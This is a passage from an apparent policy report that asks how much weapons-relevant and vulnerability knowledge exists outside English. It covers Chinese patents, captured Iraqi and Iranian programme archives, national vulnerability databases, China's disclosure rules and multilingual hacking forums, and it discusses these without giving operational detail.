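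The librarians objected that CNKI had cut off material in the middle of paid subscriptions, including some that libraries owned permanently. They asked for a timeline, full restoration and compensation. Separately, CNKI had already begun withdrawing some journal articles over copyright questions arising from an antitrust investigation into the company, which China's market regulator opened in May 2022. The librarians asked CNKI to stop deleting the index entries of withdrawn material. Without an entry, a researcher abroad can't tell that a paper exists, let alone ask the author for a copy.

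Access came back about a year later. According to *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), a notice from the California Digital Library to the University of California, the first resources returned in mid-March 2024 and the thesis database was fully restored in April. Some journal articles were still missing then and did not appear in CNKI's search. The notice covers only what the university buys, so it gives no date for proceedings or patents.

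The notice also shows that a normal subscription can be narrow. CNKI divides its theses into ten subject series, and the University of California takes four: literature, history and philosophy; politics, military affairs and law; education and social sciences; and economics and management. Even with access fully restored, readers at one of the largest American university systems could not use its subscription to open a Chinese thesis in chemistry or medicine. The return of library access also did not restore the bulk data that ETO had lost.

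### How many patents stay in one country

Patents are much easier to count than theses, and China dominates the totals. Inventors worldwide filed 3.9 million patent applications in 2025, as reported in Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026). WIPO gives these figures for the largest offices in 2024:

| Office | Applications in 2024 |
|---|---|
| China | 1.8 million |
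| United States | 603,194 |
| Japan | 306,855 |
| South Korea | 246,245 |
| European Patent Office | 199,402 |

China's share of the world total was 49.1%, up from 34.6% in 2014. Iran's patent office received 8,657 applications, nearly all from residents of Iran.

China's patent office received 1,927,500 patent applications in 2025, according to the IP5 Offices' *Key IP5 Statistical Indicators 2025* (2026). China IP Law Update's *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends* reports that 1,774,890 of them, about 92%, were of Chinese origin. The office also received 2,649,201 applications for utility models, a cheaper and weaker right that it grants without a full examination. Because utility models in China can protect only the shape or structure of a product, they are unlikely to add much on chemistry or microbiology, despite their number.

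An applicant who wants to protect an invention in several countries has to file in each, directly or through a regional or international system. The filings for one invention make up a *patent family*. A Chinese family that includes an American filing contains an English description of the invention, written or checked by people with a commercial interest in its accuracy. Such families are rare. WIPO found that applicants filed 96.7% of Chinese patent families from 2020 to 2022 at a single office. The share for Russia was about 95%, and the world average, which China raises, was 85.6%.

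These percentages imply that only about 50,000 of the roughly 1.5 million inventions from China each year reach a second office. Other WIPO figures support this estimate. American applicants created 165,570 families with a foreign filing in 2020 and 2021, which was 20.6% of the world total. China's share was 12.4%, or about 100,000 families over the two years, which is again 50,000 a year. The same calculation for Japan gives about 72,000 a year. Japan produced only 175,800 families in 2022, so roughly two in five Japanese inventions are also filed abroad. Not all of those foreign filings are in English, since a Japanese company may file only in China or South Korea.

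Filing abroad is expensive, so applicants do it for the inventions they value most. Many of the Chinese patents filed only at home are probably of little interest, especially since local governments subsidised filing for years. Xie and Freeman saw a similar pattern in journal articles. But a method with no export market can still work, and commercial value is a poor guide to weapons relevance.

### What a patent explains and what it leaves out

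A patent is one of the few technical documents that must, by law, explain to the public how an invention works. In return, the state gives the inventor a temporary monopoly. Under the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, members must require applicants to disclose an invention clearly and completely enough for "a person skilled in the art" to carry it out. Most patent offices publish an application 18 months after the first filing, whether or not they later grant a patent.

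A patent only has to let a skilled person carry out the invention, so an applicant can omit whatever a trained specialist would already know and can leave the specialist a reasonable amount of experimentation. Most countries do not require the applicant to disclose the best way of carrying out the invention. American law still does, but since 2011 withholding it has not been grounds for cancelling a patent. Companies routinely patent the general idea and keep the production details as trade secrets.

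Broad claims can also cover far more than the applicant has tested. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), a case about cholesterol drugs, the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that a patent claiming every antibody with a certain effect was invalid. Amgen had described the exact composition of 26 antibodies, but the claim might have covered millions, and the court found that other scientists would have needed long trial and error to find the rest. Many patents with similar problems never reach a court.

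American patents may describe experiments that nobody has performed, provided the text doesn't present them as done. Applicants conventionally use the present or future tense for these experiments, but readers can easily miss the distinction, and a translation from or into Chinese, which has no verb tenses, may lose it. On average, then, a patent is probably a worse guide to a procedure than a good thesis on the same subject, although it is far easier to find.

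### Secrecy orders

Governments can block publication of patent applications they consider dangerous. In the United States, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects, the office imposes a secrecy order, which bars the inventor from disclosing the invention and holds back the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it indefinitely. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, most of them renewals. The office receives around 600,000 applications a year, so new orders affect a very small fraction of them.

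China and Russia have systems for secret patents. China also requires a security check before anyone files abroad for an invention made there, so a sensitive Chinese invention may be missing from foreign patent offices even if its owner wanted protection overseas. Japan had no general system of this kind from 1948 until May 2024, when an economic security law introduced one for selected fields of technology.

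Secrecy orders and the classification of theses share a weakness, because both depend on an official recognizing the danger before publication, and officials screen mainly for military value to the state. Some weapons-relevant patents could get through because the applicant describes an ordinary industrial use. The number of patents withheld is not a measure of how many get through, since it counts only the cases that officials caught.

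### Machine translation

A reader can usually get a full English version of a recent Chinese patent in seconds, so the 96.7% figure is not an estimate of how many Chinese patents lack an English equivalent. Patent offices must compare each application with everything already known, in any language, so they have invested heavily in machine translation. The European Patent Office offers free translation into English from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian and other languages. WIPO has its own translation system, the Chinese and Japanese offices provide English machine translations of their patents, and Google's patent search displays translated text alongside the original. No comparable public service covers the Chinese, Russian or Iranian thesis collections, where a reader must first obtain the text and then translate it.

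A machine translation is often good enough to count as an English equivalent. But patent offices warn that their translations have no legal force, and the most serious mistakes are small ones, such as a wrong technical term, a lost "not" or a garbled number. An examiner who only needs to know whether an idea is new can tolerate such errors, but someone trying to repeat a procedure may not notice them. Translations of older patents are less reliable because they start from scanned pages and copy any errors in the recognised text.

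Machine translation also lets an English-only hazard filter check some patents written in other languages. If a crawler collects the English translation of a Chinese patent, the filter can assess that translation like any other English document.

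## Records of past weapons programmes

Programme records are documents that a state or group produced inside a weapons programme, such as technical reports, budgets, purchase orders and minutes of meetings. Their writers never meant outsiders to read them, unlike the work that thesis rules and secrecy orders cover, which is on its way to publication. Programme records usually become public because a state loses control of them or decides, often decades later, that it no longer needs to keep them secret.

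### How the records become public

The largest releases of records follow wars. The 1907 Hague Convention lets an occupying army seize movable state property that is useful for military operations, and lawyers have read that to include government files. Montgomery (2012), in *Saddam Hussein's Records of Atrocity*, found no rule on when the files must be returned. The United States customarily copies them and eventually returns them. It returned most of its captured German records between 1953 and 1968 but withheld those that touched on national security, according to Montgomery and Brill in *The Captured Baʿthist State Records from the 2003 Iraq War*.

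Other records surface through trials. In 1991 Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq seized 18 tons of party and secret-police files, which documented poison-gas attacks on Kurds among many other crimes. The originals went to Baghdad in 2005 as evidence against Saddam Hussein and his lieutenants. A court mainly needs to know who gave the orders and who died, so trial records tend to contain far more names than technical detail.

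Information about past weapons programmes also becomes public through archive releases, leaks and memoirs. Governments normally review their files before releasing them from an archive. Leaks get no official review, and memoir writers decide what to include, sometimes under a secrecy agreement.

Programme records are in some ways more worrying than peer-reviewed science, because their purpose is explicit and they can include failures, suppliers and working details that a journal would cut. In other ways they are less worrying. No independent referee has checked them, and officials wrote many of them for superiors who punished bad news, so a report of success may be false. They are also meant for readers who work in the programme and already have the tacit knowledge needed to use them.

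Some records of past weapons programmes are forgeries. Kevin Woods, a retired American officer who led a study of the Iraqi files, told Congress that his team could often establish that a document came from the Iraqi bureaucracy, but this did not show that its contents were true. Journal editors rarely doubt an author's identity, but they often doubt the result.

Four collections show how much the terms of release vary:

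| Records | Who decided on release | Original language | How much is in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi state documents | The US government, under pressure from Congress | Mostly Arabic | 15% of the captured documents by August 2006 |
| Iranian nuclear archive | The Israeli government | Largely Persian | Selected documents; no public total |
| Japanese biological programme | Soviet and American authorities, later also Japanese ones | Japanese, with later accounts in Russian and English | A published trial record and many American reports; no total for the rest |
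| Soviet biological programme | Mainly former participants; Russia has not opened the technical files | Russian | Memoirs and histories, but no open technical archive to translate |

### The Iraqi documents

American forces captured the Iraqi documents in 2003 while searching for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The documents filled about 48,000 boxes in a warehouse in Qatar. A congressman put the total at more than 2 million pages, whereas Montgomery puts it at about 100 million. Montgomery's figure is far more plausible, because 2 million pages would be only about 42 per box.

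The processing centre in Qatar grew from 12 people in May 2003 to about 1,000 in September 2005. Linguists there sorted and scanned the files, wrote a short summary of each and translated those that looked useful to the military. Their first priority was to find evidence of Iraq's supposed weapons. Investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

Some politicians and journalists thought the intelligence agencies had missed something. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Data Mining Iraqi Documents* (2005), a memo to the defence secretary that December, proposed making the records searchable and opening an archive at an academic institution. Peter Hoekstra, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, and Senator Rick Santorum wanted a much broader release and introduced bills to force one. They hoped that Arabic readers would translate the documents and find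 new evidence about the threat Iraq had posed. The intelligence agencies opposed a broad release, but President Bush approved it.

The release began in mid-March 2006 on a US Army website. The Weekly Standard, a magazine that had campaigned for it, counted only nine documents from the Iraq war in the first batch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Captured Iraqi Documents Look Strangely Familiar* (2006) pointed out that one of the released files was a printout of an article from the federation's own website, with a handwritten Arabic cover page.

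The government had reviewed and cleared the documents. ODNI's announcement, *Office of the Director of National Intelligence Releases Captured Documents* (2006), described a "risk management approach" meant to protect national security and the privacy of Americans and innocent foreigners. ODNI, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, also warned that it had not determined whether the documents were authentic or accurate, or whether the translations were reliable.

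Daniel Butler, an ODNI official, explained the release procedure at a hearing on 6 April 2006, which the House Committee on International Relations published as *The Iraqi Documents* (2006). Linguists with security clearances compared each file with the release criteria and made a recommendation. An intelligence analyst then approved or rejected it, without needing more senior approval. Butler said the policy was to "be biased toward release". In just over three weeks the office had released more than 1,300 files, over 70% of those it had reviewed.

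Butler helped assess five suspect documents, and the office withheld four of them as probable forgeries. At the hearing, members of Congress questioned him mainly about authenticity and a document that could embarrass Russia.

The first complaint about weapons information came that same month, when United Nations inspectors objected to a document about Iraq's chemical weapons programme. The government removed it about a week later. Kerr reports in *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist* that Iraq had earlier given the inspectors the same document under Security Council resolutions. They therefore recognised the danger quickly.

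In September the site began to post documents about Iraq's nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War. In October, scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, protested to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the laboratories. *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site* (Broad 2006), a *New York Times* report, quotes an official who said the objections "stayed at the midlevels". But NNSA managers passed the warning to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which removed two documents and left the site running.

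The site closed on the night of 2 November, after the *New York Times* had asked about the nuclear documents. The newspaper's experts described about a dozen of them as a basic guide to building an atomic bomb. ODNI said it had suspended access while it checked that the content was suitable for the public. An NNSA official told Broad that, as far as he knew, his agency had not reviewed any of the documents before their release.

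Accounts of the period often include a formal warning from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The inspectors' concern is well attested, but the evidence for a formal warning is mixed. Two European diplomats told Broad that the agency's head of safeguards had raised the matter with the American ambassador in the last week of October. The ambassador's spokesman denied it. Later in November an IAEA official told Kerr that inspectors had been worried but that the agency had not yet warned Washington when the newspaper published its story.

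Sources also disagree about how much harm the release could have done. Montgomery writes that the nuclear documents went far beyond anything else on the internet. The Federation of American Scientists was sceptical in *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, because the basics of bomb construction had been public for decades and newspapers had raised similar alarms many times. The federation was right to resist the word "cookbook", since a document can add to what is public and still leave its reader a very long way from a weapon. But the fact that the basics were public doesn't settle whether these particular documents went further, and the Livermore scientists were better placed to judge that.

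### Why the review missed them

The volume alone made a careful review impossible. Congress heard that the collection contained more than 585,000 files. If the office had reviewed about 1,850 in its first 23 days, its rate was about 80 a day, and the whole collection would have taken about 20 years. Officials were promising to finish in about one year, which would have required linguists to review around 1,600 files a day when the military also needed them for the war.

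VOA Korea quoted Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld as saying that the documents would be released "without, in many cases, having been read or translated or analyzed or checked". Butler told Congress that someone had looked at every document. Both statements could be true if many of the documents got only a brief look. By August 2006, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses, only 15% of the captured documents had English translations. An expert who did not read Arabic would have had to rely on a linguist's summary for most of the rest.

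More linguists would not have solved the whole problem, because a good translator can render a technical report accurately without knowing which parts of it are dangerous. People at the NNSA, its laboratories and the United Nations did know, but the procedure Butler described had no step for sending them the relevant files before release. One expert told Broad that the two nuclear documents removed in October were "on everybody's list". If so, the government could have caught at least those two by sending every file with a weapons-related summary to the NNSA, which would have taken much less work than having specialists read everything. The *Deep Ignorance* filter uses the same two-stage approach.

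The plan also required the government to publish the documents before it knew what was in them, because supporters wanted the public to find out. Reuel Marc Gerecht, a former CIA officer who supported the release, thought that only outsiders could review the material competently. He may have been right about the government's shortage of Arabic readers, but outsiders can point out a dangerous document only after everyone has access to it.

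Arabic slowed the Iraqi review and cut the specialists off from the text, but reviewers make this kind of mistake in their own language too. In January 2002 the *New York Times* reported that the American government was selling declassified documents on the production of biological weapons. Officials then withdrew many thousands of documents from public access. Those documents were in English, came from the government's own files and had also passed a review.

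Afterwards the government was more selective. From 2010 to 2015 the Defense Department ran a small research centre where scholars could study copies of some captured records. By the time it closed, the centre had processed and translated about 143,000 pages, roughly 0.14% of 100 million. The United States shipped 35,504 boxes of originals back to Iraq in May 2013 but kept the files on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

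### The Iranian nuclear archive

Israel gave specialists all the material it took from the Iranian archive but released only a selection to everyone else. Its agents took the documents from a warehouse in Tehran at the end of January 2018, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the operation on 30 April. They took about 55,000 pages and 55,000 computer files, which Israeli officials estimated to be a fifth of the archive. Most of the material dates from 1999 to 2003.

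The Israeli government gave full copies of the archive to the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France. Netanyahu showed some documents in his speech, and journalists and academics received others. In January 2019 a group from Harvard travelled to Israel for a briefing. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports that the group saw copies of selected documents and photographs, and a few originals. Their hosts had blurred the details of weapon designs.

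None of the visitors read Persian or was an expert in authentication. Kindler's *Risky Business*, drawing on a later seminar with two of them, reports that they worked from translations their hosts supplied. They were open about these limits, acknowledging, for instance, that they could not say whether documents elsewhere in the archive contradicted the ones they saw. They still found the archive convincing because it was detailed and agreed with what was already known about Iran's programme. Iran says the archive is a fabrication.

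Israel chose which documents to release, so the public part of the archive is a poor guide to the whole. It wanted to show that Iran had planned to build nuclear weapons and had concealed the plan. Documents about decisions, budgets and organisation could show this without a usable weapon design. Outsiders therefore learned a good deal about Iran's intentions and much less about its methods. They also have to trust the Israeli government's choice of documents and its translations.

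At least one former Israeli official proposed putting the entire archive online so that more people could analyse it, essentially the argument Hoekstra had made about Iraq. Arnold and colleagues strongly advised against this because the archive contains weapon designs. Their advice seems right, especially since the archive is much more concentrated than the Iraqi one. Iran had sorted and indexed the paper records of a single weapons programme in hundreds of binders, whereas the Iraqi boxes held the paperwork of an entire state.

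### The Japanese and Soviet biological programmes

Most of what the public knows about the Japanese and Soviet biological weapons programmes comes from historians, courts and former participants. Neither country has published anything like a full technical record.

Japan's best-known biological warfare organisation, Unit 731, operated in occupied north-eastern China until August 1945, when its staff destroyed much of the evidence. American investigators then interviewed its scientists and wrote reports in English. In return for the information, the United States shielded the scientists from prosecution. The Soviet Union tried 12 Japanese servicemen in Khabarovsk in December 1949 and published a record of the trial the following year in several languages, including English. Many people in the West dismissed it as propaganda. In the early 1980s, the American journalist John W. Powell used declassified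 American documents to bring the immunity deal to wide attention.

The United States sent most of its captured Japanese military records back to Japan in 1958, after scholars had microfilmed a small part of them. A law passed in 2000 ordered American agencies to look for remaining classified files on Japanese war crimes, and by 2007 they had released more than 100,000 pages. Most of these were American government records, written in English. In 2018 Japan's national archives released a list of 3,607 people who had served in Unit 731. The list matters a great deal to historians and victims' families, but it has no technical value.

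The Soviet biological weapons programme became known mainly through people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and told British intelligence about it. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's managers, moved to the United States in 1992 and published a memoir in English in 1999. Another scientist, Igor Domaradskij, published his memoir in Russian in 1995 and in English in 2003. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, but Russia has kept the military laboratories and their files closed.

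Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas used interviews with former participants and the available documents to write a long history, published in 2012. It is in English, as is much of the other important work on the subject. The accessible literature on these two programmes is therefore mostly in English, while most of the original technical files are destroyed or closed, so web crawlers cannot reach them.

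### Review before publication

States also try to keep weapons-relevant research out of the open literature, usually by classifying it. A government or its contractor marks a project secret at the start, and the results go into restricted reports instead of journals. Scientists in the Soviet biological programme published some ordinary microbiology openly but wrote up their weapons work in classified reports.

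Some countries also check manuscripts from civilian institutions. In the Soviet Union, a commission at the author's institute had to certify that a paper contained no secrets, and state censors also checked it. Russian institutes still use such expert commissions. In 2015 *Nature* reported that an institute at Moscow State University had told its biologists to have all manuscripts cleared before publication. In China, institutions must check material for state secrets before they release it, under a secrecy law that the government last tightened in May 2024.

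The American approach is narrower. Under a 1985 presidential directive, basic research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and classification is the proper way to control it when national security requires. Nuclear weapons information is the main exception, since American law restricts it from the moment it is created. Japan's constitution forbids censorship, and the country has no general system for clearing academic papers.

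Review of this kind avoids two of the weaknesses of the Iraqi website. The reviewers read the language, and many are colleagues who understand the subject. They also see manuscripts one at a time, before publication. They can make a country's published science considerably less hazardous without noticeably reducing the number of papers. If one manuscript in 10,000 is weapons-relevant and review stops 80% of those, the published rate falls to about one in 50,000. Multiplying the country's output by the rate at which its scientists do weapons-relevant work would then overstate the number of hazardous papers fivefold.

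Nobody outside these systems knows the real percentage. As with theses and patents, review probably stops deliberate weapons work far more often than dual-use work from civilian departments. Some review has more to do with politics than with weapons, such as the central approval that Chinese authorities required in 2020 for papers on the origin of COVID-19.

Secrecy can also reveal that a weapons programme exists, though not how its work is done. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one too.

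## Security research and vulnerability reports

Secrecy orders and manuscript reviews are meant to keep dangerous details out of print, but security researchers usually want such details published, and much of their literature is deliberately public. When they find a vulnerability (a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use), they normally tell the maker, who issues a correction called a patch. Somebody then publishes a description so that users know they need the patch.

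Vulnerability research also dates quickly. In *Sleight of hand*, a report on China's handling of software flaws, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) compare the flaws to raspberries because "they go bad fast". They cite a figure of nine days between report and patch in 2018 and 2019. By contrast, a correct laboratory procedure from 1975 still works, because chemical reactions do not change. Some vulnerability research stays useful for longer, since some owners install patches years late or never, and general skills outlast any single flaw.

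Defenders need this literature as much as attackers do, because a hospital can't protect a server from a flaw it doesn't know about. Moonshot's removal of security material from Kimi's training data therefore probably hurt defenders too. By contrast, few doctors would need a procedure for making a pathogen more dangerous.

Most flaw reports are not weapons-relevant. A typical database entry lists the product, the kind of flaw and its severity, but contains little about how to exploit the flaw. A detailed write-up with working attack code can be weapons-relevant if the flaw affects something whose failure would do serious damage.

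### The national databases

The common reference point is CVE, a list funded by the US government that gives each publicly known flaw a number. The US National Vulnerability Database takes its entries from CVE and adds severity scores and product details. China has two databases with similar names. CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team, runs the CNVD, mainly to warn defenders. A centre under the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, runs the CNNVD. The two databases appear below as CNCERT's database and the state security database.

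*A Comparative Analysis of NVD, JVNDB and CNVD* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 500,000 records from the American, Japanese and CNCERT databases, covering late 2014 to January 2024, and matched them by CVE number. *Red Vulns Rising*, Edwards's analysis for the security company Bitsight, compared both Chinese databases with CVE. The main comparison for Russia is an older study, *Pavlov’s Digital House* (2018), by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future.

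| Database | Operator | Coverage compared with the US database or CVE |
|---|---|---|
| China (CNVD) | CNCERT/CC | 39.5% of US entries, plus 23,820 entries with no US match |
| China (CNNVD) | Centre under the Ministry of State Security | Nearly all of CVE |
| Japan (JVNDB) | JPCERT/CC and the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Nearly all US entries, plus 447 without a CVE number |
| Russia (BDU) | FSTEC, a federal security agency | About 10% of US entries in 2018 |

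The 23,820 unmatched entries in CNCERT's database are the best candidates for flaws not recorded in English. About 73% of them concern regional software, especially Chinese systems for managing websites, and 76.6% have no valid link to a source. An unmatched entry may still have an English equivalent. Edwards found one without a CVE number that closely matched a flaw on the CVE list, though nobody had connected the two.

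Japan's database adds very little to the American one. It imports almost everything from the United States and publishes in both English and Japanese. Lin and colleagues report 131,092 American entries with no match in either Asian database, but this cannot be right, because by their own count all but 212 American entries have a Japanese match. Japan's system for receiving reports is busier than one would expect from the 447 entries. It received 19,859 reports on software and web applications between July 2004 and the end of 2025, according to a 2026 report from the Information-technology Promotion Agency.

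In 2018, Recorded Future found 11,036 flaws in the Russian database, about 10% of the 107,901 in the American one. The Russian database listed 61% of the flaws that Russian state hacking groups had exploited, so the low total does not look like an effort to hide those groups' tools. The 10% figure may be too low, because the Russian agency sometimes combines several flaws in one entry, according to Dark Reading's *Russian National Vulnerability Database Operation Raises Suspicions*. It is also out of date, since the aggregator Vulners lists 74,701 Russian entries, nearly seven times the 2018 number, including some from May 2025.

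### Which database publishes first

Published comparisons of how quickly vulnerability databases add flaws seem to contradict each other. In 2017 Recorded Future measured how long flaws took to reach the American database and the Chinese state security database after their first disclosure anywhere on the web. Over the two years to September 2017, the average was 33 days for the American database and 13 for the Chinese one, SC Media reported. Recorded Future's *The Dragon Is Winning* attributes the gap to the American database adding flaws only after they appeared in CVE, to which companies could submit late, while Chinese staff had to watch many sites to keep up.

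Jericho (2017), in *Thoughts about CNNVD vs US NVD*, objected that CVE was never meant to deliver the latest news. It exists to give each flaw a common name, so that people using different tools know they are discussing the same one. That is a fair criticism of the headline, but the 20-day difference still mattered to anyone who relied only on the American database.

The 2026 studies compare when different databases published the same flaw, and the American database was usually first. In at least three quarters of the entries that Lin and colleagues matched, it published four or more days before CNCERT's. Japan's database published an average of 42 days before the American one until 2019 and 323 days after it since 2020, but the delays vary so widely that neither average describes a typical entry. In the 2018 study, Russia's database was 50 days slower than the American one.

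Edwards searched about 15 years of data for cases in which China published first. These cases made up 0.55% of the state security database and 0.18% of CNCERT's, or around 1,400 entries. The average lead was about three months, which would be long enough to matter. But most of the early Chinese descriptions that Edwards translated closely match the wording CVE published later, so somebody may have added the text afterwards. Neither database has an accessible log of changes, and some of the dates are plainly wrong.

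In 2017, Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* presented evidence that the ministry was probably checking the most serious flaws for use in its own operations before publishing them. Recorded Future later found that the original publication dates in the state security database had been changed, apparently to hide the resulting delays. The 1,400 early entries are therefore weak evidence that Chinese readers learned of flaws before English readers did.

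### China's 2021 rules

For at least a decade, Chinese researchers dominated international hacking competitions and the programmes through which companies pay for reports of security flaws, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Their findings reached foreign makers quickly. In 2018 China stopped its researchers from competing abroad, and in September 2021 it brought into force new rules on how people in China must handle security flaws.

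*Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), written for clients of a Chinese law firm, summarises the rules. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless they agree on early publication with the maker and two ministries assess the case. They also may not release tools made for exploiting flaws or send undisclosed details abroad to anyone except the maker. Companies that refuse to comply face fines of up to 500,000 yuan.

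The rules encourage independent researchers to report vulnerabilities to the state but don't require it. However, researchers must coordinate with the maker before they publish, and the maker then has two days to report the vulnerability to the ministry, so the ministry is informed anyway. Japan's economy ministry takes a much lighter approach. Its rules, last amended in 2024, only recommend conduct.

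The industry ministry's database does not publish flaws but passes them to the police ministry and CNCERT. Cary and Del Rosso found that a regional office of the Ministry of State Security can see reports that reach CNCERT. Some commentators predicted in 2021 that China would stockpile flaws for attacks. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* was more measured, describing opportunistic offensive use as possible. Such use did not depend on the new rules, though. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership requirements that 151 companies had to supply at least 1,955 flaws a year to the Ministry of State Security as a condition of partnership with its database. The figure is the required minimum, not a count of actual reports.

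The effect on public disclosure is clearest for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. CNCERT's database published a few hundred flaws of this kind each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso infer that makers were not getting reports from the industry ministry, because if they had been, they would have patched the flaws and CNCERT could have published them. At least one foreign company told them that it received no reports from the ministry, while reports from China had fallen sharply. Researchers may also have reported fewer flaws once they faced fines, and the published figures aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

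The rules do not explain every change. Edwards found that CNCERT added entries without CVE numbers more slowly after the rules, but the state security database had slowed nearly a year earlier and sped up again in 2025. Better matching to CVE numbers could account for part of the decline, since Lin and colleagues saw a sharp rise after 2022 in CNCERT entries with CVE numbers. Whatever the causes, China's public record now looks more like the English one than it did in 2020 and is less likely to include the details most useful to an attacker.

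China is still tightening the system. On 10 November 2026, 18 platforms that collect reports of security flaws signed a code of self-discipline with the industry ministry's database, according to Yicai's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026). The code covers everything from registering a platform to publishing a flaw.

### Russian, Chinese and Persian on underground forums

The rules above apply to people who work openly. Criminals exchange tools and advice on underground forums, many of which require registration or an invitation, so an ordinary web crawl misses most of their content. Academic collections differ widely in the languages they record on these forums and on the dark web, the part of the internet reached through anonymising software.

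*Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (Tavabi, Bartley and colleagues, 2019) draws on more than 250 forums, including many outside the dark web. *Structure and Content of the Visible Darknet* (2018) and *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022) cover all kinds of dark-web pages, from blogs to shops. *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums* (Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues, 2026) covers one invitation-only forum.

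| Collection | English | Russian | Chinese | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on over 250 forums | 37.8% | 22.4% | 15.4% | No figure |
| Dark-web pages, 2018 | 66.14% | 11.56% | 0.68% | No figure |
| 10,000 dark-web documents, 2022 | 88.55% | 5.42% | 0.38% | 0.07% |
| Paragraphs on one closed forum | 20% | 80% | None | None |

The forum collection is the most relevant to hacking, but it is old and covers 2016 and 2017 best. Its much higher Chinese share suggests that Chinese-speaking forum users mostly gather outside the dark web. The Persian figure is based on seven documents, too few to support any conclusion about Iranian hackers. These percentages probably understate Russian and Chinese, because researchers collect from the forums they can get into. Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, who spent five years gathering posts from the closed forum, write that non-English forums,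 especially closed ones, are scarce in research collections.

Of the four studies, only the one of the closed forum tests whether what people know differs by language. The researchers translated the Russian text into English, grouped paragraphs by topic and compared the keywords of every Russian topic with those of every English topic. Of the 1,667 Russian topics, 306 (18%) had no related English topic, and 127 of the 658 English topics (19%) had no related Russian topic. Some of the unmatched topics were lists of bands and television series.

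Mischinger and colleagues call the unmatched topics "pockets of knowledge", and for several Russian hacking topics they confirmed that the forum's English threads held nothing comparable. They did not look for the same information in English elsewhere, so the 18% figure does not measure how much information is unavailable in English. They found that at most 30% of the forum's authors wrote in both languages. But someone who posts only in Russian may still read English, so the barrier to reading is probably lower than that figure suggests.

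### Whether the text still matters in 2026

AI has weakened the case for worrying about individual flaw reports. CGTN's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing, led by the AI company Anthropic, had helped find more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by early October. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that public databases had recorded more than 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase over 2025 to AI. The two totals measure different things, since people can find a flaw long before anyone publishes it. For example, the disclosure ledger of the Chinese AI developer Z.ai lists 2,436 flaws, of which only 53 were public.

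The Chinese head start is tiny compared with these numbers. Around 1,400 early entries over 15 years is fewer than 100 a year, or about a thousandth of the flaws recorded in 2026. A model that can find a flaw by examining a program can do so without a report in Chinese, and patches steadily make the older reports less useful.

However, finding flaws may no longer limit attackers. VulnCheck estimates that they exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. Attackers also have to choose a target, get in unnoticed and profit from it, and a model can't learn all of that from program code. Forum posts record people's experience with these steps, some of it only in Russian. Local software is another exception. If a product is sold only in China and outsiders can't get a copy, a Chinese report may be the only description of its flaws, though it would mainly help someone attack Chinese users.

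The argument from experience is the stronger of the two, but much of the forum discussion is about fraud and theft rather than damaging attacks, and the most valuable discussions are likely to be on closed forums. Old vulnerability reports keep some value where owners never install patches, as with factory equipment that is hard to shut down. For ordinary software, a Chinese or Russian vulnerability report probably gives very little to an attacker who has a current AI model, but a defender who runs the affected product still needs to read it.

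## When the same knowledge is also available in English

A Chinese or Russian text adds nothing to the English literature if its content is already available in English. But English versions range from a complete translation to a sentence in a review article, so any count of texts without an English equivalent depends on which of these count as equivalent.

### Degrees of equivalence

Suppose a Russian agricultural institute tries twelve schedules of temperature and time for drying apple slices, and one of them keeps the slices from turning brown. The institute publishes a paper that gives that schedule in full and describes what went wrong with the other eleven.

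| Degree of equivalence | What exists in English | What a reader of it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Full translation | The whole paper | Everything, apart from translation errors |
| Parallel publication | An article by the same authors on the same result | The result and usually the schedule, but seldom the failures |
| Independent rediscovery | An article by other people who reached the result on their own | The result and a schedule that works, perhaps a different one |
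| Summary in a review | A few sentences in a survey of research on drying fruit | The result and who obtained it |
| English abstract only | One paragraph printed with the Russian paper | The result and perhaps the best temperature |

The paper has an English equivalent in only one of the five cases if a full translation is required, but in all five if any English text about the result counts. An English equivalent is defined as a text from which a reader could learn the same thing, but the definition doesn't specify what the reader needs to learn. A fruit company that wants to copy the process needs the schedule. It could get one from a translation, a rediscovery, or a parallel article that includes the schedule, but normally not from an abstract or a review. A student who only wants to know whether the schedule affects the colour could learn that from the abstract.

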